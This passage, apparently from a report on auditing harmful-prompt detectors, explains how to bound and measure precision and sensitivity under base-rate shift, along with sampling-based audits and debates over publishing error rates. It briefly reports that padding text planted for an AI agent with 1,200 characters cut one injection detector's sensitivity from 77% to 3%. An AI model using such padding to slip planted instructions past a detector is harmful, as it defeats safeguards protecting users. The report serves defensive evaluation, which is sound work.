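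### Bounds when the rates are uncertain

A reader who doesn't know the exact live mix can often put limits on it. Suppose that at most 5% of benign prompts are look-alikes and at least 20% of harmful prompts are disguised. Based on the subclass table, the example detector's false-positive rate is then between about 1% and 3%, and its sensitivity is between 0.70 and 0.90. If the base rate is between 1% and 2%, precision is between 0.19 and 0.65.

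Precision rises with the base rate and the sensitivity and falls with the false-positive rate, so two calculations are enough to find its range. Precision is lowest with a 1% base rate, a sensitivity of 0.70 and a false-positive rate of 3%, and highest with a 2% base rate, a sensitivity of 0.90 and a false-positive rate of 1%.

The same method shows which input is worth measuring:

| What the reader measures | Precision | Missed harmful prompts per 10,000 prompts |
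|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 0.19 to 0.65 | 10 to 60 |
| Base rate is 1.5% | 0.26 to 0.58 | 15 to 45 |
| Sensitivity is 0.80 | 0.21 to 0.62 | 20 to 40 |
| False-positive rate is 2% | 0.26 to 0.48 | 10 to 60 |

A company worried about its reviewers' workload should measure the false-positive rate, which is also the easiest to measure. If it is worried about missed attacks, it should measure sensitivity, because the false-positive rate doesn't show how many attacks are missed.

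Users should vary the error rates as well as the base rate. A reader who tries every base rate from 0.1% to 10% with a fixed sensitivity of 0.90 still assumes that the sensitivity is right. *Conformal Bayes under Continuous Label Shift* (2026) studies a similar sensitivity analysis for prediction intervals. Allowing for a wider family of shifts protects against more possibilities and widens the intervals, but it can't correct for a violation of the label-shift assumption.

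These bounds can also fail, because they assume that every live prompt belongs to one of the four tested kinds and that the measured rates are exact. *A Practical Upper Bound on Selection Bias Effects in Medical Prediction Models* (2026) tested a more elaborate bound, which is valid in theory but can underestimate the error when its assumptions fail, such as the assumption that the available data overlap with the target population. The errors from violated assumptions shrank as samples grew and as the selection of patients became weaker.

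### A small labelled audit

An operator can measure performance directly by labelling some live prompts. It is more efficient to sample flagged and unflagged prompts separately. Suppose that the example detector has screened 100,000 prompts, of which 1% are harmful, and that reviewers label 400 from each group:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Live prompts | 5,850 | 94,150 |
| Harmful prompts among them | 900 | 100 |
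| Prompts that reviewers label | 400 | 400 |
| Harmful prompts expected in the sample | 62 | 0.4 |

The flagged sample gives a good estimate of precision, 0.154 ± 0.035. The unflagged sample will probably contain no harmful prompts, which would make the detector's estimated sensitivity 1.00. Each labelled prompt in the unflagged sample represents about 235 live ones, so finding a single harmful prompt there would lower that estimate to 0.79. If reviewers find none, then by the rule of three the detector could still have missed up to about 700 harmful prompts, and its sensitivity could be as low as 0.56.

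Estimating how many positives were missed therefore takes the most labelling in an audit. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) suggests about 100 labelled positives as a good target for estimating sensitivity. At a 1% base rate, finding that many means labelling about 10,000 random prompts. In the example, reviewers would have to label about 46,000 unflagged prompts to measure the number of missed ones to within a fifth of its value.

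Medical researchers have the same problem when few patients with a negative test go on to have a more reliable one. *Effectiveness of VIA, Pap, and HPV DNA Testing* evaluated three screening tests on 2,331 women in India, using women with biopsy results to represent women without them who had the same combination of screening results. Such weighting removes the bias from sampling the groups at different rates, but it is inadequate when there are few missed cases, according to *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate when there are few false negatives*. In that paper's main example, doctors had verified only 97 of 6,745 people with negative tests. Its remedy is to verify a larger random sample of them, which costs money and exposes healthy people to unnecessary procedures.

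Labelling an unflagged prompt harms nobody, and operators can use scores to decide where to look. Suppose the 5,000 unflagged prompts with the highest scores contain 80 of the 100 missed harmful prompts. Labelling 1,000 of these and 1,000 of the rest gives a standard error of about 46 for the number missed, compared with 68 for labelling 2,000 unflagged prompts chosen at random. A random sample would need about 4,300 labels to match the smaller error. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the low-scoring prompts. Even if reviewers find nothing harmful in 1,000 of them, the other low-scoring prompts could contain over 250 missed ones.

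Wei and colleagues tested this approach on 1.7 million online comments, using a simple keyword filter. The filter was 95% accurate but caught only 33% of the toxic comments (its recall). Measuring the share of toxic comments among those it did not flag to within a fifth of its value puts recall between 28.9% and 37.9%. That takes about 2,250 labels with random sampling, and the best version of their method reduced this number by up to half. They recommend sorting comments by score into equal-sized groups, labelling a few in each, then using the remaining labels on the groups where the results vary most.

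Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, also give likely errors within each group a higher chance of selection. This was about nine times as efficient as random sampling with 100 labels on a handwritten digit dataset, but only 1.65 times as efficient with 50 labels on a breast cancer dataset. They measured overall error rates, so an audit of missed harm would have to favour likely misses when sampling. The method also needs scores that help predict where the errors are, and a detector's scores won't do this if it confidently passes a new kind of attack.

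A language model can search a much larger sample. At Pinterest, Dobi and colleagues cut labelling costs by more than a factor of ten this way. Suppose a model with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a false-positive rate of 0.1% labels all 94,150 unflagged prompts in the example. It marks about 184 as harmful, and people can check every one. They would confirm 90, so the detector's sensitivity is at most 0.91. The model may miss the same prompts as the detector, so this method gives only a minimum for the number of harmful prompts the detector missed.

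### Objections to publishing more

Detailed results can help attackers. Abbasi and colleagues found that adding 1,200 characters to the text an attacker plants for an AI agent lowered one detector's sensitivity from 77% to 3%. They did not check whether the longer attacks would still work, but an attacker who reads this knows to try adding text. They published the finding so that evaluators would test for this weakness, and noted that attackers already control the length of the text they plant.

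Developers can reduce this risk without withholding everything. Re-weighting requires the counts at a named setting, such as "strict", and customers can identify their setting without knowing the score behind it. The public report can group disguised requests together, while auditors and customers see results for each disguise. False-positive rates are usually less risky to publish, and they mattered most for precision in the bounds above. But leaving out the harmful subclasses makes it harder to predict misses.

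Secrecy also has limited value if attackers can send prompts and see which ones get blocked, because they can find the weakness themselves while customers remain unaware of it. The case for withholding details is strongest when a weakness is hard to discover and the developer can't yet fix it, and much weaker for the overall counts.

Companies have other reasons for confidentiality. Pinterest cites regulatory and legal obligations for withholding its prevalence figures, and also keeps the quality of its models for each policy confidential. Dobi and colleagues published a fully specified simulation instead. Outsiders can use the simulation to check the method, but not to find out how well Pinterest's system performs.

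Another objection is the cost of labels. Most of the minimum report needs no new labels, because the developer already has the four counts, the scores for other thresholds, the sampling method and the version. For subclass results, someone must sort the test cases into kinds and perhaps add cases to the smaller groups. The live audit costs the most, but a developer can scale it to the harm at stake.

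European law already requires some reporting of this kind. The Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, requires "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of automated moderation. The largest platforms must report twice a year and other services once a year, according to the European Commission's *Commission harmonises transparency reporting rules under Digital Services Act*. Companies had to start collecting data for standard templates in July 2025, and the first reports using them were due in early 2026, according to the Commission's *Implementing Regulation laying down templates concerning the transparency reporting obligations*.

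Wei and colleagues argue that "accuracy" in the Act should mean precision and recall. They note that a draft template called for only an accuracy rate and an error rate. A company could report 95% accuracy and 5% error for the keyword filter that missed two thirds of toxic comments. They also accept that a requirement that is too expensive would interfere with a company's right to conduct its business, so they looked for a cheaper way to measure recall.

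The most serious objection to re-weighting is that it can create false confidence, because the formula gives a precise answer even when its assumption is wrong. González and colleagues found that many methods that work well when base rates change are not necessarily robust to other changes, and that none worked well under every kind of change they simulated.

Withholding the error rates would not make readers more careful, however, because many would assume that the test precision applies to them. For the example detector, they would expect 95% of alerts to be true when the re-weighted figure is 15%. A developer can discourage overconfidence by publishing a range of re-weighted figures instead of a single one, along with the populations the range comes from.

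Users can write down the re-weighted figure as a prediction before they audit their alerts. For the example detector at a 1% base rate, about 62 of 400 randomly chosen alerts should be true. If reviewers find 100, the difference is too large to be chance, so either the assumed base rate or at least one of the published error rates is wrong for that traffic.
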